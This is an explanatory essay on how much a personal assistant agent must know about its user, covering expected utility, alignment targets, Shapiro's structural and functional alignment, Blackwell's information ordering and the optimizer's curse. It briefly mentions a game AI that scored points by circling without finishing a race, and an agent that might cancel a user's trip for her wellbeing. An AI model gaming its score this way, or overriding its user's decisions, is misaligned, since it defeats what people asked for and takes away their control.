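# How Much a Personal Assistant Agent Must Understand About Its User

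## The question and what counts as a user's interests

A personal assistant agent is software that acts for one person, its user (economists and decision theorists would say "principal"). It books travel, buys things, writes messages and negotiates, and it settles many of the details without asking. Earlier assistants, such as Apple's Siri and Amazon's Alexa, mostly answered single commands. The newer agents run on large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to interpret and produce language. They can plan a series of steps and carry them out in mailboxes, calendars and online shops.

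Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, define an assistant as an artificial agent that people address in ordinary language and whose function is to plan and execute sequences of actions on the user's behalf, in one or more areas of life and "in line with the user's expectations". The definition is deliberately functional, so an assistant that sends the wrong email is still an assistant, but a malfunctioning one. Users also expect things they don't state in their instructions. In the paper's example, a user asks for a restaurant table without mentioning cuisine or district. The agent asks about both, checks the calendar for clashes and shows the user some options before filling in the booking form. It should avoid actions that would surprise the user, and check with the user before trying one. This requires the agent to know something about the user,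 since it can't avoid surprising people without some idea of what they take for granted.

How well an agent must understand its user depends on what the agent can see and do. Software that sorts flights by price can serve a stranger tolerably well, but software with free access to someone's mailbox and bank card probably needs to know something about that person to serve them that well.

### A travel assistant in three stages

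Suppose a user who lives in Manchester has to speak at a conference in Lisbon that opens on a Thursday morning. At stage one, her agent can only pick one of three Wednesday flights. The first leaves at 06:10, flies direct and costs £90. The second leaves at 13:00, also flies direct and costs £180. The third leaves at 14:30, stops for four hours in Madrid, lands near midnight and costs £110.

To choose well, the agent needs to know roughly how she weighs money against sleep, and usually not much else. She may be a vegetarian, behind on her rent, or on bad terms with her manager. None of the three flights affects her diet or her relationship with her manager, and her rent matters only because it affects how much she can spend on the ticket.

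The agent's percepts are everything it can observe, including what the user tells it. Here they are her request and a page of fares. Its action set is everything it is able and permitted to do, in this case three bookings. The user's utility function assigns each outcome a number according to how much she values it. The agent cannot look this function up, so it starts with a prior, which is the set of probabilities it gives to the preferences a user might have before it has any evidence about this one. Suppose the agent starts out 60 per cent confident that she cares mostly about price and 40 per cent confident that she cares mostly about rest, and that the two kinds of traveller would value the flights as follows, on a scale of 0 to 100.

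| Flight | Value if she cares about price | Value if she cares about rest | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:10, direct, £90 | 90 | 20 | 62 |
| 13:00, direct, £180 | 50 | 95 | 68 |
| 14:30, via Madrid, £110 | 70 | 55 | 64 |

The expected utility of an action is the average of its possible values, weighted by their probabilities. For the early flight that is 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 20 = 62. An agent that maximises expected utility therefore books the 13:00, although the user probably prefers the 06:10, because the early start is so bad for her if the agent has guessed wrong. If the prior were 70 and 30 instead, the early flight would win by 69 to 63.5. The choice switches when the probability that she prefers the early flight reaches about 65 per cent. One rough fact about her therefore decides the choice, and the worst mistake loses her a night's sleep or ninety pounds.

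The agent's objective is the measure it optimises, which may differ from the user's utility function. A developer might have the agent minimise the fare plus fifteen pounds for every hour of travel, or maximise the star rating that users leave afterwards. With three flights to choose from, a crude objective like these will often select the flight the user would have picked anyway.

At stage two the agent plans the whole trip and pays for it. Three flights out, three flights back, forty hotels, five ways into town and two insurance policies make 3,600 combinations, and many more facts about her now matter. Her employer reimburses hotels only up to a limit. She has a bad knee, and Lisbon is steep. Cheap rooms are often non-refundable, so it matters how firm her plans are. The money in her account may have to cover the rent on Friday. These facts also interact. For example, a cheap hotel at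 the top of a hill suits someone with good knees, or someone with a bad knee and a budget for taxis.

At stage three the agent also reads her mail, spends money at its own discretion and answers people in her name. Its percepts have grown along with its action set, which helps because the reimbursement rule and the knee appointment are both somewhere in her mail. But its actions now affect other people. The organiser asks whether she will sit on a panel on Friday. A former colleague proposes dinner. Her manager wants to know why she is staying until Saturday, and the true reason is a job interview she has told nobody about. To reply well to any of them, the agent must know how she stands with that person, what she has already said, what she would keep private, and which friendly phrases she would regard as promises. It must also take account of her diet and her manager, which it could ignore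 at stage one.

Products on sale in late 2026 have reached stage three. Muse, the agent described in Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), has its own browser on a dedicated computer in the cloud, works across the apps a person uses daily and learns from their conversations. It sends email, books travel and makes purchases, and it connects to Instagram and Facebook to find out more about its user, according to the Oman Observer's *Meta rolls out AI agent that can send emails and book travel* (2026). It can also sell a car or get a bill lowered, as Revell (2026) reports in *Meta introduces Muse, a personal AI agent that can send emails*, so it deals with people whose interests conflict with the user's. Muse can also act with some information it cannot see, such as a person's stored passwords (Meta, 2026).

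OpenAI's agent schedules meetings and arranges travel, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. Google's rival agent links to Gmail, Calendar, Drive and more than fifty outside apps, drafts and sends email, and runs jobs on a schedule, according to Google's *Meet Tasks in Gemini*. Every connection stays off until the user turns it on. Newsroom America reported that since November Google's agent can also call businesses, analyse utility bills and complete purchases under a spending cap.

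Users decide how much an agent may do. Muse, for example, has separate permissions for reading and writing. It needs approval for sensitive actions but goes ahead with routine ones the user has already authorised. Meta's executives told Axios that Muse does not ask about everything because people who must approve every small step start to approve by reflex (*Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*, 2026). An agent that cannot keep asking has to work out a lot for itself.

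### What the user leaves unsaid

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, illustrate the difficulty with an example from an office. A chief executive asks an employee to help increase the company's profits. She hopes, without saying so, that the employee will not conspire to have her replaced by somebody more effective or hack into a competitor's bank account, though both would raise profits. She could explicitly prohibit these two actions, but there are too many others to list, so the employee has to infer the rest from context.

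*Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a delegated task by its objective, constraints, available resources, permissions and the conditions under which it counts as done. An ordinary request such as "Book me the cheapest flight on Wednesday" contains only an objective and one constraint. The user leaves the rest to the agent's judgment, usually without noticing that there was more to specify.

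Preference learning means getting an AI system to behave according to a person's preferences when that person has not spelled them out. In 2020, Critch and Krueger expected personal assistant software to become one of its commercial uses within the decade. They describe the task as a balance between literal obedience and independent judgment, and an agent can err in either direction. A factory system that takes "as many paperclips as possible" literally is dangerous, while one that makes no paperclips will soon be replaced.

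Judgment requires knowing more than how the user behaves, because behaviour is an unreliable guide to preferences. Critch and Krueger express the problem as B(p) = b, where p is a person's preferences, b is their observable behaviour, and B is the mental process that leads from one to the other. The agent observes b and has to infer p, but B also depends on what the person believes, remembers and is paying attention to. They imagine a doctor who prescribes penicillin to a patient with a known allergy. Her intern could conclude that she wants to harm the patient, but the sensible conclusion is that she does not know about the allergy. They also imagine the head of a law firm who replies "Thanks for the update" to a long email from a company she would love to have as a client. Her assistant realises that she never reached the last line, where the company asked whether the firm would take it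 on. A stage-three agent that relied on her words and read them as a refusal would have concluded the opposite of what she wanted.

Literalism still has some support. Critch and Krueger report experiments by Milli and Dragan in which a robot and a human did better together when the robot took the human's behaviour literally than when it treated the behaviour as a lesson, even when the human was trying to teach it. A designer might suspect that a wrong theory of the user does more damage than no theory. That is a reason to be cautious about clever inference, but it doesn't help the agent fill in what the chief executive left out.

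### Four things an agent might serve

So far "what the user wants" has passed for a single thing. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, separates several targets at which one could aim an AI system, and four of them matter most for an agent with one user: the literal instruction, the preference that past choices reveal, the preference the user would have if she were rational and well informed, and her wellbeing. (He also discusses the intention behind an instruction, which is roughly what the chief executive's employee had to reconstruct, and moral values, which bring in everybody else.)

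The four can each favour a different choice for the Lisbon trip. The user writes, "Book me the cheapest flight on Wednesday." On her last twenty trips, she has nearly always paid extra to leave around midday. Her sister, whom she has not seen for years, has just moved to Madrid and said so in an email the user has not opened. If the user read it and thought it over, she would take the flight with the four-hour stop. She is also recovering from pneumonia. Her doctor has warned her that flying this week may set her back, and the organisers would accept a talk by video. She has carefully considered both the warning and the video option, and would still travel.

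| What the agent serves | What it does | What it has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Her instruction | Books the 06:10 | Her sentence and the fares |
| Her past choices | Books the 13:00 | Her booking history |
| Her preference on reflection | Books the 14:30 via Madrid | The unread email, what her sister means to her, how she weighs that against sleep and health |
| Her wellbeing | Books nothing and arranges a video talk | Her medical condition, and some account of what makes a life go well |

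An agent at stage one could not have produced this table. It has only three flights to choose from, so at least two of the four targets must lead to the same choice. Wellbeing and habit would both lead to the midday flight, which is the least tiring if she must fly. Only an agent that can write to the organisers has a fourth option. Designers of a flight picker can mostly ignore which target is right, but this becomes harder with each action they let the agent take.

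Each of these targets has problems. Following instructions literally can produce results the user didn't want, as in the story of King Midas. Gabriel gives a modern example of an AI system that learned to maximise its score in a boat-racing game by going round in circles without ever finishing the race. An agent can get data on past choices, but people choose things that harm them, out of ignorance or addiction, and people with few opportunities learn to want little. Past choices also provide no information about situations the user has rarely been in, such as emergencies, where a good decision may matter most. And many different sets of preferences fit the same record of choices. If the user always flies at midday, she may like those flights, or her employer's travel desk may never have offered her anything else.

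Reflective preference corrects for ignorance and bad reasoning, but it requires the agent to filter what it observes, and the agent cannot learn from observation exactly what the filter should be. Gabriel also cites Hume for the point that even a perfectly informed and consistent person may want something self-destructive.

Wellbeing avoids that difficulty but raises others. Some philosophers hold that wellbeing is simply the satisfaction of a person's desires, in which case the last two rows of the table should not differ as they do. Most accounts are broader and include health, security, education, autonomy and relationships. These accounts allow a different objection to the last row, because an afternoon with an estranged sister is surely worth something too, and the agent would need a way to weigh it against a slower recovery.

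An agent that cancels the user's trip for her own good also takes a decision that was hers to make. Gabriel and colleagues worry that people with such benevolent assistants could lose control of their lives. They suggest that an agent is aligned with its user when it benefits her at her request and in a way she expects. On that view, the agent should presumably tell her about the email from Madrid, perhaps mention the doctor's warning once more, and then book the flight she asks for.

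A user's interests are what is good for her or what she would want on reflection, rather than what she said or chose. The pneumonia case shows that what is good for her and what she would want on reflection can conflict. They still belong together for the question of how much an agent must understand, because the agent can't learn either one directly from her words or her record. It needs to know a good deal about her to infer them.

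### Whether satisfying preferences is the right aim

Much research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act reliably in line with human values, takes the simpler view that an agent should satisfy its user's preferences as far as it can. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls this preference matching. It rests on a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. The theorem shows that if a person's preferences obey certain axioms of consistency, then some utility function represents them, which means she always prefers the option with the higher expected utility.

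This result is attractive for an agent because it turns "understand the user" into the definite task of learning one function just well enough to rank the available actions. That means comparing three numbers at stage one and an enormous range of purchases and replies at stage three. The agent needs to know more about the function at later stages, but it doesn't need a different kind of knowledge.

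Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that the function exists in the form the theorem needs. One of the axioms requires that the user can compare any two options, and people sometimes cannot. Their example is a choice between a democratic country with a severe risk of poverty and a materially secure country without political freedom. A person may prefer neither without regarding them as equal. Experiments have found such gaps in real preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that preferences are not basic, because people construct them case by case from reasons and values. A user may form some preferences only while talking to the agent. Preferences also change as people learn, reflect, or get used to their circumstances, and they depend on other people's wishes and on social norms. A ranking that the agent learned from one part of the user's life may therefore be a bad guide to another.

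A defender of preference matching can reply that a utility function may take in as much context and history as one likes, including the value of keeping a promise made last month. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues grant this but point out a drawback. Without limits on its form, a utility function could assign a value of one to exactly the twenty trips she has taken and zero to everything else. That function would fit her record perfectly but be useless for the twenty-first trip.

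They do not reject scores and rankings everywhere. In fairly narrow settings, people are usually willing to trade one value against another, and their examples are buying groceries, doing maths homework and planning travel. Most travellers readily trade quality against cost and time against comfort. The argument therefore doesn't apply to stage one or most of stage two. It applies at stage three, where the agent moves between her money, her job and her family over months, and where there is no exchange rate between a candid answer to her manager and a quiet job search for the agent to discover.

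Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a different standard for an assistant that broad, the ideal of a good assistant. A good assistant does not assume it knows for certain what the user wants, and does not apply a preference from one context to another without good reason. It recognises when a choice is hard and helps her make it well without pretending to know the answer. It respects the values behind her requests, lets them change without steering them, and takes account of other people. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues leave the exact content of the ideal open and think society will have to settle it.

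This changes what the agent has to know more than it reduces the amount. The agent no longer needs a complete ranking of everything that could happen to her, which may not exist. It does need to know her reasons as well as her choices, and where its knowledge of her stops. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that it must still learn each user's preferences in order to help. It also needs some knowledge of her to recognize when it should ask. An agent that has no idea her Saturday in Lisbon is a secret will not ask what it may tell her manager before it checks the calendar and sends a friendly reply that reveals the trip.

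## What an agent must perceive to serve its user

An agent can keep its user's secret only if it can tell from what it observes that something is secret. This is hard because people and software represent the world in different terms. A user thinks about whether an evening was pleasant or her job is safe, while her agent has listings, messages and timestamps.

*Designing embedded agents to optimize end-user objectives* (Schoppers and Shapiro, 1998) addresses this mismatch in control systems. The machine can only draw distinctions that its sensors support, but its users judge it by its safety or throughput. Schoppers and Shapiro proposed scoring the machine by its users' criteria, whether or not it could perceive those criteria. They then calculated how small changes in the events the machine influences would affect its average score over time, so that a designer could improve the machine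 step by step.

Shapiro and Shachter (2002), in *User-agent value alignment*, treat the mismatch as a problem of trust. When a principal delegates to an agent with different aims, economists' usual answer is an incentive. An employer who can't watch her salesman pays him a commission, so that he gains when she does. This works because both can count sales. But Shapiro and Shachter consider a principal and an agent who lack even a common description of the problem, such as a person and a device with a limited range of percepts and actions. They identify conditions necessary for trust between the two, and prove by construction that it is always possible to create them.

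Shapiro and Gervasio (2003) summarise the result in *Adaptive Interfaces for Value-Driven Agents* and credit it to Shapiro's 2001 doctoral thesis. The result depends on two conditions, structural alignment and functional alignment.

### Two descriptions of one evening

Suppose the traveller in Lisbon accepts her former colleague's invitation to dinner and tells the agent to book a table for two. How much she values the evening depends on the price, the length of the walk (she has a bad knee) and whether her colleague, who is allergic to shellfish, can get a proper meal. These three features make up y, and her utility is U(y). The agent's booking service shows only each restaurant's price and distance, which make up x. The agent's objective, R(x), gives a number to each combination of price and distance.

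Structural alignment holds when the agent can affect the user's utility only through features that also enter its own objective. Shapiro and Gervasio define it as a relation of conditional independence, which means that for anyone who already has one piece of information, a second piece adds nothing about a third. For every action a that the agent might take,

P(U(y) | x, a) = P(U(y) | x).

The left side is the probability of each level of utility given both x and what the agent did, and the right side is the same probability given only x. In the Lisbon example, the condition requires that a person who knows the price and the distance learns nothing more about how the dinner will go from hearing the restaurant's name. That is false if one of the restaurants serves only seafood.

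An agent is functionally aligned when it always picks the available action its user would prefer. Structural alignment makes it possible to find the right weights for the features in the agent's objective, but it doesn't guarantee functional alignment, since an agent could have all the right features and still give them the wrong weights.

### From the right features to the right choice

The user's expected utility from an action is an average over everything the agent might perceive as a result:

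E[U(y) | a] = Σ P(x | a) × E[U(y) | x, a], summed over all x.

This is true of any probabilities whatever. Under structural alignment the action adds nothing once x is known, so it drops out of the last term:

E[U(y) | a] = Σ P(x | a) × E[U(y) | x].

Now the designer sets the agent's objective, for each x, to the utility that the user can expect when the agent perceives x. That is, R(x) = E[U(y) | x]. Substituting this gives

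E[U(y) | a] = Σ P(x | a) × R(x) = E[R(x) | a].

The user's expected utility therefore equals the agent's expected score for every action. An agent that chooses the action with the highest expected score also maximizes the user's expected utility, which is functional alignment. Multiplying R by a positive number or adding a constant to it preserves the order of the actions, so the agent's choice stays the same.

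The proof requires only that the average utility for a given x be the same whichever action led to it, which is slightly weaker than full independence. It also requires the agent to be right about P(x | a), the probability that action a leads to x. An agent with a perfect objective will still choose badly if it believes that a closed restaurant is open. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* distinguishes failures of alignment, where the preferences of the person and the machine differ, from failures of competence. Shapiro and Shachter's conditions deal with alignment.

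An agent also learns things before it acts, such as which restaurants have a table that night. The same steps apply with those facts held constant. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) sets up the problem this way, with a context that the action cannot affect and outcomes that it can. Its utility function also depends on the action itself. For example, a user may mind that her agent told a restaurant she was a food critic, even if the table was excellent. In that case, y has to include the agent's action as well as its outcome.

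### Three restaurants

Three restaurants have a table free. The user knows the district from an earlier trip, and the probabilities here are hers.

| Restaurant | Price a head | Walk | Chance her colleague can eat | Value if he can | Value if he can't | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seafood | €30 | 10 min | 10% | 90 | 10 | 18 |
| Grill | €30 | 10 min | 95% | 90 | 10 | 86 |
| Italian | €45 | 25 min | 95% | 65 | 5 | 62 |

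The user would choose the grill. But the agent sees €30 and a ten-minute walk for both the grill and the seafood restaurant, so R has to give them the same score. If the designer uses the average of their values, which is 52, the agent books the Italian restaurant, which scores 62. The user then pays more and walks further for a dinner she likes less.

The designer can't fix this by adjusting R, because the features don't distinguish between the two cheap restaurants and so both always get the same score. If that score is below 62, the agent books the Italian. If it is above 62, the agent has no reason to prefer the grill to the seafood restaurant and may well pick the seafood restaurant, where her colleague can't eat.

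The average is also unstable when structural alignment fails. Suppose the designer had calculated it from past dinners at restaurants that cost €30 and were ten minutes away, and nine out of ten were grills. The score would be 0.9 × 86 + 0.1 × 18, or about 79, and the agent would book one of the cheap restaurants at random. The average, E[U(y) | x], then depends on how somebody chose restaurants in the past, and it changes when the agent starts choosing differently.

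If the agent's objective also includes cuisine, R can give 18 to cheap nearby seafood, 86 to a cheap nearby grill and 62 to the Italian, so the agent books the grill. Cuisine is a surrogate feature, something the agent can observe that stands in for something it can't. It is imperfect, since one seafood restaurant in ten has a decent steak and one grill in twenty has nothing the colleague can eat, but the scores already include those chances. In Shapiro's simulated driving agents, the time to impact with the nearest car is a similar surrogate for safety.

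The agent still has no information about the colleague's allergy, or even about what an allergy is. The user knows about the allergy and accounts for it by giving seafood a low score. What an agent must understand about its user therefore depends partly on how much she has already expressed in scores. A designer who can't get those scores has to give the agent more to perceive, perhaps the colleague's emails, and some way to work out what they imply.

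A designer can also restore the condition without improving the agent's perception, by taking the seafood restaurant off the agent's list. Price and distance are then enough to tell the remaining two apart. Shapiro and Gervasio recommend encoding the legal alternatives separately from the preferences over them, so that the objective matters only where the agent has a choice. When a designer removes an option, the objective no longer has to distinguish it from the others.

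A higher value of a surrogate isn't always better for the user. Many people would have the agent book the highest-rated restaurant because they assume that better reviews mean better food, but *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) notes that such inferences aren't justified in general. They hold under the monotone likelihood ratio property, which requires each rating to be at least as strong evidence of high quality as the rating below it. Suppose good restaurants average three stars 20 per cent of the time, four stars 60 per cent and five stars 20 per cent. Bad ones, some of which buy reviews, get three stars 50 per cent of the time, four stars 20 per cent and five stars 30 per cent. If half of all restaurants are good, a four-star restaurant has a 75 per cent chance of being good and a five-star restaurant only 40 per cent. An agent whose objective always rises with the rating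 would therefore choose the restaurant that is less likely to be good. The rating is still useful, because an agent that maximises E[U(y) | x] would use it to choose the four-star restaurant.

### Why every agent can meet the condition

Structural alignment is always possible. To prove this, let x be the full record of the agent's observations and actions. Since x includes the action, someone who knows x learns nothing new from being told the action. The condition therefore holds for any user and any agent.

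In the dinner example, the restaurant's name goes into x, and the user gives each restaurant a score: 18, 86 and 62. The agent then needs no information about price, distance or cuisine. Even a program with no percepts can pick the largest of three numbers, and it will be functionally aligned. But the user has had to evaluate each restaurant herself, which is most of the work she wanted to hand over. Shapiro and Gervasio acknowledge that without good surrogate features the number of assessments can become very large, and in 2003 they were still looking for ways to reduce it. Good surrogates save effort because a single score can cover every nearby grill.

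In their method, the designer first equips the agent with surrogates for some of the features that determine the user's utility. The designer then runs a series of "simultaneous assessment experiments", in which the agent registers a situation as x, the user evaluates the corresponding situation in her own terms, y, and the designer sets R(x) to her expected utility. The user doesn't have to learn the agent's way of describing the world. If she attends ten dinners that the agent records as cheap, nearby seafood, and only one goes well, her average utility comes to 18 without anyone having to mention shellfish.

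Shapiro and Gervasio call one consequence of this kind of alignment the "be all you can be" guarantee. An aligned agent will do everything it can to maximise the user's utility, and the designer knows this before the agent starts to learn from its environment. This matters because a learning agent may end up doing things that nobody foresaw. If its objective is aligned, it gets better at serving the user as it gets better at raising its own score, so she doesn't have to worry that it will become more skilled at something she dislikes. Shapiro and Gervasio think this should make people more willing to trust highly autonomous agents with a wider range of tasks.

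The guarantee covers only the person whose utility is in the objective. The colleague's allergy affects the agent's choice because the user cares whether he eats. If she didn't, seafood restaurants would score higher, and a perfectly aligned agent might choose one despite his allergy. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that expected utility theory does not specify which preferences are acceptable.

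### What coarser perception costs

"Everything it possibly can" depends on what the agent can perceive. Suppose the user has never been to Lisbon, and the two cheap listings are called Mar Alto and Casa Rui. One is the seafood restaurant and the other is the grill, but neither she nor the agent can tell from the names which is which. Each is now worth 52 to her, so she would book the Italian, which is worth 62, and so would the agent. Structural alignment holds because the agent does what she would have done in its place, even though she misses a dinner worth 86 ten minutes from her hotel.

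In both versions the agent can't tell the restaurants apart and books the Italian. When the user knows Lisbon, the agent is misaligned, because she could have told it something that would have changed its choice. When she doesn't, the agent is aligned but serves her 24 points worse than it could with one more percept. A disappointed user can't tell from the booking alone which of these has happened.

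David Blackwell's *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) and *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953) develop a general way to compare sources of information. A source produces signals with probabilities that depend on the true state of the world. Here the state is which of the two restaurants is the grill, and a cuisine label is a signal. One source is a garbling of another if a fixed procedure, possibly a random one, could produce its signals from the other's without any further information about the state. Deleting the label garbles it, and so does misprinting it one time in five.

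*Learning from a Mixture of Information Sources* (2026) gives Blackwell's theorem in a form that applies directly to an assistant. Any decision maker who updates beliefs by the rules of probability can do at least as well with source P as with source Q, in every decision problem, if and only if Q is a garbling of P.

The "if" half means that finer perception never makes an ideal agent worse off, whoever its user is and whatever it can do, because the agent can ignore detail it doesn't need. The value of the extra detail depends on the choice. An accurate cuisine label is worth 24 points at this dinner. If the label is wrong one time in five, the restaurant marked "grill" has an expected score of 0.8 × 86 + 0.2 × 18, or 72.4, so the label is worth about 10 points. If it is wrong two times in five, that restaurant's expected score falls to 58.8, which is less than the Italian's, so the agent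 chooses the Italian and the label is worth nothing. An accurate label would also be worth nothing if the Italian were the only place with a table.

The "only if" half of Blackwell's theorem implies that when neither source is a garbling of the other, each is better for some decision. *Weighted Garbling* (2024) describes Blackwell's order as quite demanding and says it leaves many sources unranked. An agent that reads menus and one that reads the user's calendar are an example, because menus show what a restaurant serves and the calendar shows who is coming.

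The ranking of two information sources can reverse when the agent gains a single option. Compare the label that is right four times in five with a website that shows the full menus but is down half the time, at random. If the Italian is full, the agent gets 72.4 with the label. With the website, it gets 86 when the site is up and 52 when it has to guess, for a lower average of 69. If the Italian has a table, the label still yields 72.4, but the agent with the website can book the Italian whenever the site is down, which raises its average to 74. A designer who chose the label before the Italian became an option would therefore need to switch to the website.

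*Weighted Garbling* proposes a more permissive comparison for such cases. Roughly, one source is conditionally more informative than another if it is better in Blackwell's sense given some event that is itself uninformative about the state. The website meets this condition because it is better than the label whenever it is up, and whether it is up has nothing to do with the food. This comparison is useful if the agent can wait for the site to come back, but much less useful if it has to book now.

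Blackwell's 1953 paper also introduces a weaker comparison, which considers only problems with a fixed number of possible actions. When the world has just two possible states, this is equivalent to the full comparison. With more states, one information source can be at least as good as another for every choice between two actions but worse for some choice among several. Testing an agent's percepts on choices with few actions therefore doesn't show whether they are adequate for choices with more.

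An agent can also lose information by summarising what it has perceived. An exercise in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* concerns a signal with an unknown bias and a second, noisy signal about that bias. For restaurants, the first could be a rating from a district where reviewers are generous, and the second an estimate of how generous they are. An agent that keeps both numbers can learn more about quality than one that subtracts the estimate from the rating and keeps only the result. Suppose that quality, generosity and the error in the estimate each have a variance of 1, and the rating has no other error. An agent with only the corrected rating can reduce the variance of its uncertainty about quality from 1 to 1/2. An agent with both numbers can reduce it to 1/3, because it knows how noisy the estimate is and subtracts only half of it. A profile that stores conclusions about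 a user and discards the messages behind them may lose information in the same way.

### Numbers the user has to supply

The proof takes E[U(y) | x] as given, but someone has to estimate it. The user assigns a value of 10 to an evening on which her colleague can't eat, assuming that he only goes hungry. He might instead eat a sauce with shrimp in it and end up in hospital. Suppose she puts the chance of that at one in a hundred at the grill and at zero at the Italian restaurant, where nobody cooks shellfish. If she gives a serious reaction a value of −2,000, the grill has an expected value of about 65 and is still the best choice. At −3,000, its expected value falls to about 55 and the Italian restaurant is the better choice. Very few people could say confidently which figure is right for them. Observing many dinners wouldn't help much either, because such reactions are rare and she would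 rather not see one. For some comparisons, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue, a person's preferences may not correspond to any number.

A user can also go wrong because she misunderstands the agent. According to *Goal Alignment* (2023), most research on misspecified objectives is about how unintuitive it is to state a goal as a reward function, but users may specify the wrong objective for many other reasons. Tulli, Chetouani and colleagues examine requirements that users never state at all. These could be particularly common when the user and the agent understand the task differently, since she may wrongly assume that the agent will always behave in a certain way. If waiters where she lives always ask about allergies, she may assume that booking services do too, and that the kitchen will have something ready. She then rates the seafood restaurant as highly as the grill, and the agent follows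 her scores and books a table where her colleague can't eat.

The agent could infer the scores from the user's behaviour instead of asking questions, but behaviour also depends on what a person believes and notices, as in Critch and Krueger's examples. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (2023) studies this problem in small grid mazes containing notches, some of which a person may fail to take into account. One goal may be out of reach for anyone who ignores the notches, so a person may walk to the other goal even though she prefers the first. A program that assumes she sees the whole maze correctly will conclude that she prefers the goal she went to. The proposed remedy is to infer jointly from her path what she values and how she represents the maze.

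Even accurate utilities may not be enough, because the derivation depends on averaging. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) reviews evidence that most people, in most circumstances, are more averse to risk than expected utility theory allows. Suppose one table is worth exactly 60, and another has a 70 per cent chance of being worth 90 and is otherwise worth 10. The risky table has an expected utility of 66, so the agent books it. A cautious user might weigh the better outcome by the square of its probability, 0.49, which lowers the risky table's value to about 49, and she would take the safe one. The designer can't correct for this by adjusting R(x) for one situation at a time, because the user's caution applies to the whole spread of outcomes. The paper treats whether an agent should copy its user's caution as an open question that depends partly on their relationship.

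### When the link between x and y changes

R(x) combines the user's values with a fact about her surroundings, namely how often each y occurs with each x. Suppose she travels from Lisbon to a fishing town where half the grills cook mainly prawns. Her values are the same and the agent reads every label correctly, but a cheap nearby grill is now worth 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 10, or 50, to her. The agent's objective still scores it at 86, so the agent books it over an Italian restaurant worth 62. The guarantee no longer applies, and the agent can't detect this from its own scores.

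The link can also break within Lisbon. The following week she has dinner with a client who loves shellfish. The low score for seafood, which was right because of her colleague's allergy, now stops the agent from choosing the restaurant the client would have liked best. The designer can add the companion's name to x, so that R holds a separate score for seafood with each companion. Then the agent also has to find out who is coming, and somebody has to supply a score for each person she might eat with.

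Some surrogates are more reliable than others. A list of each kitchen's allergens would have worked in both towns because it bears directly on whether her colleague can eat there, whereas the word "grill" is only a clue to what the kitchen cooks. But an agent has to compare the list with the diners' needs, so it must still know about the allergy.

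## How a larger action set magnifies errors about the user

Without good surrogates, structural alignment may require a score for every possible history (a full record of what the agent observes and does), and the number of histories grows very quickly. Suppose that at each step the agent receives one of 10 percepts and then takes one of 10 actions. Each step can go 100 ways, so a five-step task has 100⁵, or 10 billion, possible histories. A user who scored one every second would need a little over 300 years to finish. Doubling the actions to 20 per step multiplies the number of histories by 32.

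Surrogates, such as a hotel's features, reduce the number of values the agent needs to learn. Suppose the agent describes each Lisbon hotel by its price, the steepness of the walk and the cancellation terms, with four levels of each. There are then 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations to value, however many hotels the city has. If the values of the three features add, the user needs to supply only 12 numbers, one for each level of each feature. With ten such features, there would be about a million combinations, but the user would need to supply only 40 numbers. On the same assumption, the 3,600 versions of the whole trip, with its flights, hotels, transfers and insurance, would need only 53 numbers.

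Adding up the values of separate features is justified when the user doesn't care how the levels of those features are combined. A choice between two coin tosses can test this. One toss gives her either a cheap hotel on flat ground or an expensive one up a hill. The other gives her either a cheap hotel up a hill or an expensive one on flat ground. Both give her an even chance of a low price and an even chance of a flat walk. If her values add, she will be indifferent between the two tosses, and between any other gambles that give each feature level the same chance.

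The traveller with the bad knee would fail the test, because a steep walk matters much less to her when a cheap room leaves money for taxis. Suppose she values the cheap flat hotel at 90, the cheap steep one at 80, the expensive flat one at 60 and the expensive steep one at 10. The toss between the cheap flat and expensive steep hotels is worth 50 to her, and the toss between the other two is worth 70. The additive scores that fit her values best are 100, 70, 50 and 20, so each is wrong by ten points, but the order of the four hotels is unchanged. With forty hotels, several will probably be within ten points of the best, and the agent may pick the wrong one.

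The designer can fix this with fairly few numbers, 16 to score price and steepness together and four for the cancellation terms. But somebody has to know that price and steepness interact, and that interaction depends on her knee and her budget.

### Choosing the highest estimate

However the options are scored, the scores are estimates, so an agent that books the highest-scoring option favors options it has overestimated as well as those that are truly better. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that the chosen option therefore tends to disappoint, even when every estimate is right on average. In their simplest example, three options are all truly worth zero, and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85. With 30 options, it averages about 2, according to a textbook passage quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse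 and How to Beat It*.

When all the options are equally good, the agent's choice may disappoint the user but can't harm her, because no other option would have been better. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse*, give figures for three options whose true values differ. As the gap between neighbouring options grows from one standard deviation of the estimation error to three, the average disappointment falls from 0.54 to 0.07, and the share of cases in which the agent finds the best option rises from 73 to 98 per cent. An agent choosing among three flights of very different value to the user can therefore usually find the best one with fairly rough estimates.

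To see how a larger action set affects the user, suppose the options' true values vary too, and that the values and errors are all independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Value and error then contribute equally to the spread of the scores, so on average half of any high score is error.

| Options | True value of the best | Agent's score for its choice | True value of its choice | Shortfall from the best |
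|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 0.73 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 0.95 |

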